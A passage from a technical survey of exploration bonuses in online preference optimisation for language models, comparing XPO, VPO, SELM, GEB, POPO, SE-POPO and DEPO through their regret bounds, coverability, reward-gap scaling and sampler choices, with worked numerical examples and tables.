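3. Ask a rater to compare them, and add the result to the data.
4. Choose the next policy from the class $\Pi$ of available policies by minimising

$$\sum_{i \le t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i).$$

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the best policy it has produced, which developers can pick with validation data.

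The first sum makes the policy's implicit reward agree with the raters. The second, the optimism bonus, lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy writes, even though some of them are good. Because probabilities add up to one, this raises the probability of other responses, and the first sum penalizes shifting probability to responses that raters have already rejected.

The bonus solves the two-response problem on which online DPO gets stuck. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, the reference policy generates the better response once in 12 attempts, and both responses in the first comparison are the worse one. The DPO loss is then the same for the reference policy and the ideal policy. But the log-probability of the worse response is about $-0.09$ under the reference policy and $-7.6$ under the ideal one, so any positive $\alpha$ breaks the tie in favour of the ideal policy. The next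 round then almost certainly includes the better response. A label that favours the worse response may return the learner to the reference policy, but every further round in which the sampler generates the worse response adds another $7.5\alpha$ to the ideal policy's advantage in the loss.

### Splitting the shortfall into two parts

The proof that this works in general starts from an exact identity. Write $\nu$ for the sampler and $\pi^*$ for the ideal policy. The ideal value $J(\pi^*)$ is the same whichever responses one computes it from, so it equals the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the sampler's responses. Subtracting $J(\pi)$, and then adding and subtracting the average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses, gives

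$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\beta\log\pi - \beta\log\pi^*\big]}_{\text{lack of optimism}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r_\pi - r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\hat r_\pi - r\big]}_{\text{prediction error}},$$

where $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward.

The first part is negative when the policy gives the sampler's responses less probability than the ideal policy does, and the bonus directly lowers it. The second part is the error in the predicted reward difference between a response from the policy and one from the sampler. In XPO, raters compare such pairs, so their labels provide evidence about this error.

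Minimising the loss controls both parts together. The ideal policy predicts every reward difference correctly. Since the chosen policy does at least as well on the loss as the ideal one, it satisfies, apart from sampling noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\beta\log\pi_t - \beta\log\pi^*\big] + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\big(\text{mean squared error on past pairs}\big) \;\le\; 0.$$

A policy that fits past comparisons badly must therefore be optimistic enough to make up for it.

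One gap remains, because the shortfall depends on prediction error for the new policy's responses, while the data contain the responses of earlier policies. A policy could fit all the old pairs and still be wrong about responses that no earlier policy wrote. Xie and colleagues limit how often this can happen through a property of the policy class called coverability:

$$C_\Pi = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{x,y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

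Here $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses, and the minimum is reached by the one that covers all the policies best. For a single prompt, $C_\Pi$ equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in the class gives that response. If a thousand policies each always generate a different response, $C_\Pi$ is 1,000, and a learner may have to try those responses one by one. If the policies mostly spread their probability over the same responses, $C_\Pi$ is close to 1.

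Coverability differs from the coverage factor $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the reference policy covers the ideal one. In the two-response problem, an even mixture of the two candidate policies gives each response at least half the probability that either candidate does, so $C_\Pi$ is at most 2, while the coverage factor at $\beta = 0.01$ is about 268,000. XPO gains the most in problems like this one, where the reference policy covers the ideal policy poorly but the policy class as a whole is easy to explore.

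Under coverability, the average shortfall is at most of order $(\alpha/\beta)\,C_\Pi$ plus a noise term that shrinks as $\alpha$ or $T$ grows. If $\alpha$ is too small, noise can distort the fit, but setting it too large uses labels on responses that were never promising. The best $\alpha$ scales as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### What the XPO theorem guarantees

With that choice of $\alpha$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

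$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_\Pi \,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V_{\max}$ is a bound explained below. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy therefore takes about $C_\Pi \log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, times $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2 e^{4R_{\max}}$ and some logarithms. For rewards that are linear in known features, a more general version of the theorem replaces $C_\Pi$ with roughly the number of features.

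The bound avoids the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ that appears in the lower bound for online DPO. It still has a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, because large reward gaps are hard to learn from comparisons. This factor is about 55 for $R_{\max} = 1$ and about 485 million for $R_{\max} = 5$. Later algorithms remove this factor.

Until then, the theorem shows an advantage for XPO over passive sampling only when $\beta$ is quite small. If the rewards in the two-response problem are scaled up to $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}/2$, online DPO can stay stuck for $\tfrac12 e^{R_{\max}/(8\beta)}$ rounds. Going by the exponents alone, this exceeds $e^{4R_{\max}}$ only when $\beta$ is below $1/32$, for any $R_{\max}$. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, XPO may well explore better than online DPO, as it does in the two-response problem, but the worst-case bounds don't prove it.

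The theorem also rests on several assumptions.

- Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the class contains the ideal policy.
- No policy in the class changes the log-probability of any response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ from the reference. With $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this allows a factor of about 22,000 in either direction.
- Training finds the exact minimiser of the modified loss.

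When the sampler's response loses its comparison, the DPO loss and the bonus both push its probability down. The logarithm has no lower limit, so without a bound on log-probabilities, the loss could keep falling forever as training drove that one response's probability toward zero. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues clip the log-ratio in the bonus to between $-500$ and $500$, which keeps training stable but is a far looser limit than 22,000 to one.

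Exact minimisation is harder to achieve. Xie and colleagues note that their loss is non-convex even for policies whose log-odds are linear in a set of features, so gradient descent can stop at a point that isn't the minimum. The plain DPO loss is convex for such policies, but adding the bonus makes it non-convex. They expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, and note that the loss becomes convex once $\beta$ is at least about $R_{\max}$. Online DPO is already efficient at those values of $\beta$, so the loss may be hard to minimise in the cases where exploration is needed.

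The bound is also too loose to predict how many labels a real model needs. An 8-billion-parameter model stored with 16 bits per parameter belongs to a class with $\log|\Pi|$ of about 89 billion, so the formula gives a number of labels larger than anyone will ever collect. Almost all learning theory has this problem with large networks, which learn from far less data than such counts imply. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the only bound on coverability that requires no knowledge of the policies is $10^{500}$. The true value could be far smaller, since language models put most of their probability on similar text, but Xie and colleagues don't estimate it for a real model.

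Finally, the algorithm they ran differs from the one in the main theorem. They drew both responses from the current policy and computed the bonus on those responses, although they warn that doing so can fail to explore at small $\beta$. They also used only three rounds, with $\alpha$ set to 0.00001, 0.000005 and then zero, so the last round was plain DPO. At the start of training with their $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss pushes each log-probability with a weight of 0.05, 5,000 times the largest $\alpha$.

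### Two close relatives with different guarantees

Cen and colleagues reach a similar loss from the side of the reward function. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), starts from the recipe and deals explicitly with the shift in rewards that comparisons can't determine. They fix a calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and consider only reward functions whose average over its responses is zero. The best attainable value then becomes

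$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. Adding it to the fit gives the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi$ over responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, this is XPO's bonus with a different scale for $\alpha$. Reversing its sign pulls the policy towards $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which Cen and colleagues use as a form of caution in offline training.

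Their theorem covers rewards that are linear in $d$ features, with parameters of size at most $C$. The regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{2C + C/\beta}\,\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and logarithms are left out. The growth with $T$ matches that of the upper-confidence method in ordinary bandits. However, the factor $e^{C/\beta}$ is what exploration was supposed to avoid. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 163,000.

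The factor comes from the choice of second response. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, but its proof depends on the error on pairs made of one response from the policy and one from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If the policy rarely generates the responses that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ does, the data contain almost no such pairs, and the proof accounts for the mismatch with a worst-case probability ratio. XPO collects these pairs directly by taking its second response from the sampler. This sampling choice, rather than the bonus, accounts for most of the difference between the two theorems, but Xie and colleagues dropped it in their own experiments.

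SELM, the method in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), cancels the shift by measuring a policy's reward relative to the reference policy's average reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. After the same substitution, the objective is the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi$ over the reference policy's responses. This added term is again XPO's bonus up to scale.

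The procedure around the bonus differs more. SELM makes the newly trained policy the reference for the next round, so the bonus pushes each policy away from its predecessor instead of from the original model. For each prompt, SELM generates one new response and ranks it together with two responses from an existing dataset. It then trains on the best and worst of the three, so some training pairs contain no new response.

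Zhang and colleagues prove that the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which implies on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. They credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues and say that the algorithm in the theorem is closer to XPO than to the one they ran. Read literally, their bound can still be exponential in $1/\beta$, although the $e^{2R_{\max}}$ inside its square root looks milder than XPO's factor. This is because they use $R_{\max}$, rather than $R_{\max}/\beta$, to bound the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy can raise a rare response's log-probability by nearly 10.

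### Does the bonus change the policy at all?

Li and colleagues argue that the recipe behind these methods fails under the usual KL penalty, because fitting with the bonus leads to the same policies as fitting without it. In their proof, the best attainable value for a reward $r$ is $\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ turns the expectation into the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, leaving only the DPO loss.

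This is easy to check with two responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a common response 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and let $\beta = 1$. The table gives the bonus for several pairs of rewards, first as the plain recipe defines it, then with the rewards shifted so that their average under the reference policy is zero.

| Reward of common response | Reward of rare response | Best policy's probability of rare response | Bonus, plain recipe | Bonus, average reward fixed at 0 |
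|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 8 | 69% | 6.07 | 0.77 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.6% | −0.10 | 0.20 |

Adding 5 to both rewards raises the plain bonus by 5 without changing the fit to the comparisons or the policy. Li and colleagues are right about the plain recipe, and the problem is arguably worse than they suggest, because the shift can be arbitrarily large and the training loss therefore has no minimum.

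Fixing the average reward removes this freedom. The bonus then equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which depends on the policy. It is 0.77 when the rare response's reward is higher by 3, and 0.20 when it is lower by 3. When two explanations fit the labels equally well, the bonus therefore favours the one in which the rare response is good.

VPO and SELM both remove the freedom in this way. VPO's calibration condition sets an average reward to zero, and SELM's subtraction has the same effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that SELM's extra term remains after the substitution. They object to VPO on the grounds that developers have no access to a distribution under which the average reward is zero. The difficulty seems to lie elsewhere, because comparisons don't determine the shift in the rewards. One can choose any fixed distribution and shift the rewards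 until their average under it is zero, without affecting the policy.

Their other criticism of VPO is better founded. They report that in practice VPO uses rejected responses in place of samples from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Which responses are rejected depends on the raters and on the policies used so far, but the derivation requires a fixed distribution independent of the algorithm. The practical bonus still changes the policy, but it no longer equals the value it is supposed to represent.

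XPO also avoids this problem. Its bonus is the log-probability of particular responses, which varies across policies, and its proof uses the regret identity, so it doesn't need to fix a shift in the rewards. When both responses come from the current policy, as in the experiments, the bonus pushes the policy away from recent policies instead of from the reference. The bonus still affects training in this case, but the main theorem no longer applies. Li and colleagues also point out that XPO's identity depends on the logarithm in the KL penalty and so doesn't extend to other penalties. This limits where the method applies but doesn't show that it fails under KL.

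For other penalties, the plain recipe can do harm. Li and colleagues show that under forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the penalty, the bonus becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, up to a constant factor. This is the useful bonus with its sign reversed, so it is largest when the policy equals the reference. They prove that the bonus also pulls the policy towards the reference for a broad family of divergences.

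### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues propose a test for whether a bonus is optimistic. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the bonus and $\pi_s$ the mixture of all policies that have generated responses so far. The test requires

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{B}}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right) < 0.$$

The bonus must raise a response's probability more strongly if past policies have rarely generated that response. Because $\pi_s$ is hard to compute, the reference policy takes its place.

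Their corrected bonus, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), keeps the form of the recipe but lets the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference probability as well. This extra dependence offsets the pull of the penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, and after dropping constants, the result is simply

$$\mathcal{B} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\big],$$

where $u$ is a function that the developer chooses. If $u$ depends only on the policy's probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, it passes the test whenever it decreases as that probability rises and stays above 1. Li and colleagues try $2-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $1+\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, and give matching forms for forward KL and the Hellinger distance.

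Earlier bonuses have the same form. Setting $u = 1 - \log\pi$ gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, and a more complicated $u$ gives VPO's. So the practical losses that Li and colleagues set out to correct pass their test under KL. Their work corrects the method used to derive those losses, and its main practical benefit is that it provides bonuses for penalties other than KL.

But passing the test doesn't guarantee useful exploration. The derivatives are computed as if each probability could change alone, but probabilities add up to one, so only differences between the pushes matter. At the start of training in the two-response problem, when the policy still equals the reference, the pushes are as follows.

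| Bonus (average over reference responses) | Push on common response | Push on rare response | Where probability moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log\pi$ (XPO, SELM) | −1 | −1 | Nowhere |
| $-\pi$ | −0.9 | −0.1 | To the rare response |
| $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | −0.91 | −0.53 | To the rare response |
| $1/\pi$ | −1.1 | −10 | To the common response |

All four bonuses pass the test, but the last one initially moves probability away from the rare response. It may behave differently in real training, because Li and colleagues compute it only on rejected responses to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. They criticise VPO for the same kind of substitution.

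The first row is a concern for XPO and SELM. The KL divergence from the reference is smallest when the policy equals the reference, so the average bonus has zero gradient there. The bonus is also tiny near that point. Rating the rare response 0.1 higher gives a bonus of 0.0005, compared with 0.77 for rating it 3 higher. Gradient descent from the reference policy therefore gets no initial direction from the average bonus, which mainly amplifies changes already caused by the comparisons or by chance. The proof of XPO avoids this problem by assuming an exact search of the whole policy class, which would find the large gain from favouring the rare response.

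The test also doesn't measure the size of the push. If a response has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Unless an implementation rescales these probabilities, $-\pi$ is negligible and $1/\pi$ is enormous. The logarithm avoids this problem because its push on the log-probability is the same for common and rare responses. Li and colleagues' theorem establishes when a bonus passes the test, but not how many comparisons the resulting algorithm needs.

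Using the reference policy in place of past sampling also means that GEB treats low reference probability as a sign of uncertainty, although a response can have a low reference probability without being uncertain. A string of random characters has an extremely low reference probability, but nobody doubts that raters would reject it. Similarly, a response that the reference policy rarely generates still counts as unexplored after raters have judged it a thousand times, because the reference probability never changes. Only the DPO term uses those labels. In XPO's theorem, the reference policy is instead a fixed baseline for measuring rewards, and a response counts as uncertain only while policies that fit the data disagree about it.

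## Refining the bonus: large reward gaps, the second response and past data

The number of comparisons in XPO's theorem contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that every earlier guarantee had it too. Later work attributes much of this dependence to the second response in each pair, the opponent, which can be far weaker than the first.

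### A weak opponent hides differences between strong responses

Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards 8 and 9, and raters compare each with the same opponent. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons per response at which the expected difference in win rates equals its standard error. A difference of one standard error is only weak evidence, but using the same threshold for every opponent lets us compare them.

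| Opponent's reward | Win rate of the reward-8 response | Win rate of the reward-9 response | Comparisons per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.966% | 99.988% | 10,200 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 190 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 29 |
| 8 | 50% | 73.1% | 8 |

If raters compare the two responses with each other, about four comparisons are enough.

The cause is the shape of the sigmoid. Its slope is 0.25 when two rewards are equal and about 0.0003 when they differ by 8. Converting an error in an estimated win probability into an error in the reward gap requires dividing by the slope, which multiplies the error by 4 in the first case and by about 3,000 in the second. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential factor to this division in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The earlier proofs bound the error in win probabilities, which labels measure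 directly, and then divide by the smallest possible slope, roughly $e^{-R_{\max}}$.

The gap between rewards of 8 and 9 matters a lot when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward higher by 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000.

Chen and colleagues argue that large reward gaps are common in practice, for example on questions with a single correct answer. If raters prefer the correct answer 99.9% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of 6.9. Human raters also make mistakes, which makes comparisons with a weak opponent even less informative. If they choose at random 2% of the time, telling responses with rewards 8 and 9 apart still takes about four direct comparisons, but doing so by comparing each with a response of reward 0 takes about 470,000 comparisons per response instead of 10,200.

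### A bonus on the chance of winning

Chen and colleagues change both the bonus and the opponent. Their basic method, POPO, fixes a sampler $\nu$ for the second response and chooses the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)}(\pi) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\nu}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y) - \hat r_\pi(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward, as before. The expectation is the win rate against the sampler that the policy's own implicit reward predicts. Of two policies that fit the labels equally well, POPO takes the one with the higher predicted win rate.

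This bonus avoids two problems with the earlier ones. It depends only on differences in reward, so the shift that comparisons can't determine cancels out. It also stays between 0 and 1, so training can't keep lowering the loss forever by pushing one response's probability towards zero. But when the sampler is the reference policy, the average bonus still has zero gradient at the start of training.

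The first theorem concerns win rates, not rewards. After $T$ comparisons, the average shortfall in win rate against the sampler is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{T}} \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

up to logarithms, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $d$ is a number of features and $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the highest reward, ignoring the KL penalty. $R_{\max}$ doesn't appear at all. But that is partly because the target is easy. Against an opponent of reward 0, a policy that settles for the reward-8 response loses only 0.02 percentage points of win rate.

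A lemma shows when a good win rate implies a good reward. Let $y^\star$ be the best response and $y'$ the opponent. If $y$ beats $y'$ by at most 1 in reward, then

$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^\star \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

The proof splits into cases. A lead of at most 1 gives $y$ a win rate of at most 73%, so if the best response wins at least 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by several percentage points. This difference is enough because the reward shortfall cannot exceed $R_{\max}$. The same argument works if $y$ wins less than 45% of the time. In the remaining case, all the gaps are small and the sigmoid is steep.

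So the method needs an opponent that no response beats by much. A developer with a much stronger model could use its responses as the opponent. A strong opponent makes weak responses hard to tell apart, since they all lose, but the learner doesn't need to rank them.

### Climbing to a good opponent

Most developers who are training a frontier model have no stronger one to borrow from. The full method, SE-POPO, builds the opponent in stages:

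1. Use the reference policy as the sampler and run POPO for $T$ rounds.
2. Make the resulting policy the new sampler, and run POPO again from the reference policy.
3. Repeat for about $R_{\max}$ intervals in total, and return the policy from the last one.

In each interval, the policy only has to improve on the sampler by a constant amount. Suppose the best response has reward 9 and the sampler's responses have reward 0. The best response wins almost always, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must win far more than 73% of its comparisons, which means its responses' rewards must exceed the sampler's by more than 1. Learning such a policy takes few labels because it doesn't require distinguishing a reward of 8 from a reward of 9. After enough intervals, the sampler's reward is within 1 of the best response's on nearly all prompts. The lemma then applies, so a good win rate in the last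 interval implies a good reward.

The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward is of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

again up to logarithms. For $R_{\max} = 5$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, against XPO's 485 million. Neither figure is a realistic labelling budget once the other factors multiply it, but the bound shows that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't by itself force an exponential cost.

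Some of the assumptions are strong. For example, $\beta$ must be well below $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference must also be bounded, but this condition is mild, since moving all the probability to a one-in-a-million response gives a divergence of only about 14.

The more doubtful assumption is that every candidate win probability is a linear function of $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if rewards are linear in a few features, win probabilities are a sigmoid of a linear function, which is generally not linear in the same features. Giving every pair of responses its own feature satisfies the assumption, but then $d$ is the number of pairs. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to a more general measure of complexity, but they don't work out how that measure grows with $R_{\max}$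 when rewards are linear, so it could still contain some of the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$.

Their code also departs from the method in the main theorem. Computing the bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow, and reweighting old responses performed very poorly. They therefore dropped the policy's own response from the bonus and kept only

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\nu}\big[\sigma(-\hat r_\pi(x,y'))\big].$$

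They prove that this changes the bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, so the win-rate guarantee still holds when $\beta$ is small enough. The pruned bonus resembles XPO's in that both lower the probability of the sampler's responses, but the pruned bonus is bounded above. With their settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ in the first round, its initial gradient weight on each log-probability is 0.0025, compared with 0.05 for the DPO loss and 0.001 for XPO's bonus in the same experiments.

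Chen and colleagues did not use the staged opponent, which removes the exponential, in their experiments. They drew both responses from the current policy, reset the reference in every round, and stopped after three rounds, the last without a bonus.

### Choosing the opponent

XPO draws the second response from the reference policy because its proof measures all rewards against that fixed baseline. Xie and colleagues note that any other fixed distribution would also work, as would a uniform mixture of all previous policies. The mixture improves slowly, because at any point half its draws come from the first half of training so far.

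The cost of a fixed, weak baseline is more than a loose end in the proof. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct a problem with three responses, of reward 0, $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}-2$. The reference policy nearly always writes the first and gives each of the others a probability of $1/\kappa$. Both good responses keep beating the opponent. Until one of them loses, the optimistic fit gives both the highest possible reward, and the policy splits its probability evenly between them. With probability at least 1/64, this lasts for

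$$\min\{\kappa,\; \tfrac12 e^{R_{\max}}\}$$

rounds. For $R_{\max} = 8$ and a large $\kappa$, that is about 1,500 comparisons, and for $R_{\max} = 12$ about 81,000. The proposition guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, but it is much larger when $\beta$ is small. Writing the worse of the two responses half the time costs about 0.93 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Most implementations draw both responses from the current policy, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. Xie and colleagues' warning about this choice applies even if the reference policy has good coverage, as Li and Yan prove for VPO with a second example. In their example, three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy generates each with probability 1/3. The calibration distribution, which VPO uses as its baseline for rewards, assigns the best response a probability above 1/2.

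Suppose the first comparison is between the two bad responses. The labels then contain no information about the best one. The optimistic fit raises the value of a policy relative to the calibration distribution by assuming that the distribution's usual response is poor, so it gives the best response the lowest possible reward. The next policy almost never writes that response. Both draws come from this policy, so raters keep comparing the two bad responses, and nothing corrects the mistake. With probability at least 16%, the shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for $\tfrac12 e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible. With $R_{\max}=1$, that is about 11,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.1$ and more than $10^{21}$ for $\beta = 0.02$, which Li and Yan cite as a value for OpenAI's InstructGPT model.

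So some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is real for this way of sampling, and the factor of $e^{C/\beta}$ in VPO's regret bound isn't just a product of loose analysis. The example does need an unlucky calibration distribution. The proposition wouldn't apply if VPO had used the reference policy for calibration, because the reference policy writes the best response only a third of the time. Still, it is odd for an exploration bonus to steer the policy away from a response that the reference policy often writes.

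Li and Yan fix both problems by updating the baseline along with the policy. The bonus measures value relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed distribution, and in each round raters compare a response from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The labeled pairs are then exactly those whose error the proof has to bound, and the opponent improves along with the policy. SE-POPO's delayed copy serves the same purpose but stays fixed for a whole interval, because its proof bounds the win rate against one fixed sampler at a time.

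The regret of the moving baseline is at most of order

$$\kappa^{\beta}\; T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

times a polynomial in $R_{\max}$, the number of responses and $\log T$. Here $\kappa$ describes how badly the reference policy disagrees with raters: if they strongly prefer one response to another, the reference writes the preferred one at least $1/\kappa$ as often. With $\kappa$ at one million and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only about 4. The growth with $T$ is slightly worse than $\sqrt{T}$, with an exponent of 0.52 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 at $\beta = 1$. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must accept such a slower rate.

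The theorem's setting is far from language modelling. It has no prompts, each response has its own separate reward, and the bound grows polynomially with the number of responses, which is astronomical for text. The theorem shows that a moving baseline removes the exponential factors in a small problem, but it doesn't cover how well the method generalises from one response to another.

### A sampler that prefers lopsided pairs

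One analysis seems to support the opposite approach. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how fast gradient descent on the DPO loss converges when the learner knows the exact gradient, as if it had unlimited labels. They prove that if the learner samples pairs uniformly, the error in every implied reward difference is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. The bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$ if some of the sampled pairs combine a response that the policy currently favours with one it disfavours. After five updates the two bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also prove that uniform sampling can't match the faster rate.

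The faster sampler picks pairs roughly in proportion to one over the slope of the sigmoid, so it samples pairs with a large reward gap more often. This compensates for the small gradients on those pairs, where the sigmoid is flat. Every reward difference then converges at the same speed, and a suitable step size cancels most of the error at once.

This doesn't contradict the advice to avoid weak opponents, because the two results concern different problems. With exact gradients, a flat sigmoid only slows the optimiser, but with a limited number of labels it makes the signal hard to distinguish from noise. Shi and colleagues also assume rewards between 0 and 1, where the slope varies only from 0.25 to 0.20 and the extra weight never exceeds 27%. With a gap of 8, the same rule would sample a pair about 750 times as often as one with equal rewards, and nearly every label would be predictable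 in advance. For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls to about 14 times the noise level, not that the faster rate continues.

For language models, they draw both responses in some pairs from the current policy. For the other pairs, they draw the first response from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second from one proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, which undoes half of that change. Combining the current and reference models' scores for each next token approximates both distributions. The second distribution is weaker than the current policy but usually stronger than the reference. None of the regret proofs covers this compromise.

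### Steering by what raters have already compared

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DEPO, a method that, unlike the bonuses described so far, keeps a direct record of which comparisons raters have made.

Counting how often raters have seen each response would be useless, because a language model rarely writes the same long response twice. DEPO counts directions in a space of features instead:

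1. Run a frozen copy of the reference model over the prompt and response. Average its last-layer hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts the next token, over the tokens of the response.
2. Shrink the result to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection. Call this $\phi(x,y)$.
3. Represent a comparison by the difference $\psi = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$.
4. Add up past comparisons in a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix.

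The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to its elliptical radius, $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$. The radius is called elliptical because pairs with equal radius lie on an ellipse, stretched along the directions raters have compared most.

If $\lambda = 1$ and raters have labelled 99 pairs with the same feature vector of length 1, another such pair has a radius of 0.1. A pair whose vector has the same length but lies at right angles has a radius of 1, and one at 45 degrees has a radius of 0.71. Along a single direction, the radius shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, as does the margin in the classic upper-confidence method. Comparisons on one prompt can also reduce the uncertainty on others, for example if hidden states encode the difference between terse and detailed answers in a similar way for different questions.

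DEPO multiplies the radius by a confidence width and adds the product to the reward gap inside POPO's predicted win rate. In theory, this favours policies whose responses would form new comparisons with the sampler's. Updating $V^{-1}$ after each label takes little compute because a standard formula avoids inverting the matrix again.

### Shortcuts that weaken the uncertainty term

The theoretical confidence width is awkward to compute, so in the practical version Zhang, Tang and colleagues rescale the radius until a typical past pair has a fixed uncertainty of about 0.02 in units of reward. This keeps training stable, but the typical uncertainty no longer shrinks as labels accumulate, and only the differences in uncertainty between pairs remain.

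Like Chen and colleagues, they also avoid sampling new responses during the update. Their objective instead rewards the policy for a sum over past pairs of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_s,y'_s) + b_s\big),$$

where $y'_s$ is the sampler's response and $b_s$ is the rescaled uncertainty. Both the pair and its features are fixed, so the policy can't change $b_s$. It affects training only by moving the point at which the sigmoid's slope sets the strength of the push. Near the start of training, where $\hat r_\pi$ is close to 0, an uncertainty of 0.02 changes that strength by 0.01%. For a pair with ten times the typical uncertainty the change is about 1%, and it makes the push weaker. If the code follows the published formula, the record of past comparisons has almost no influence on the policy early in training.

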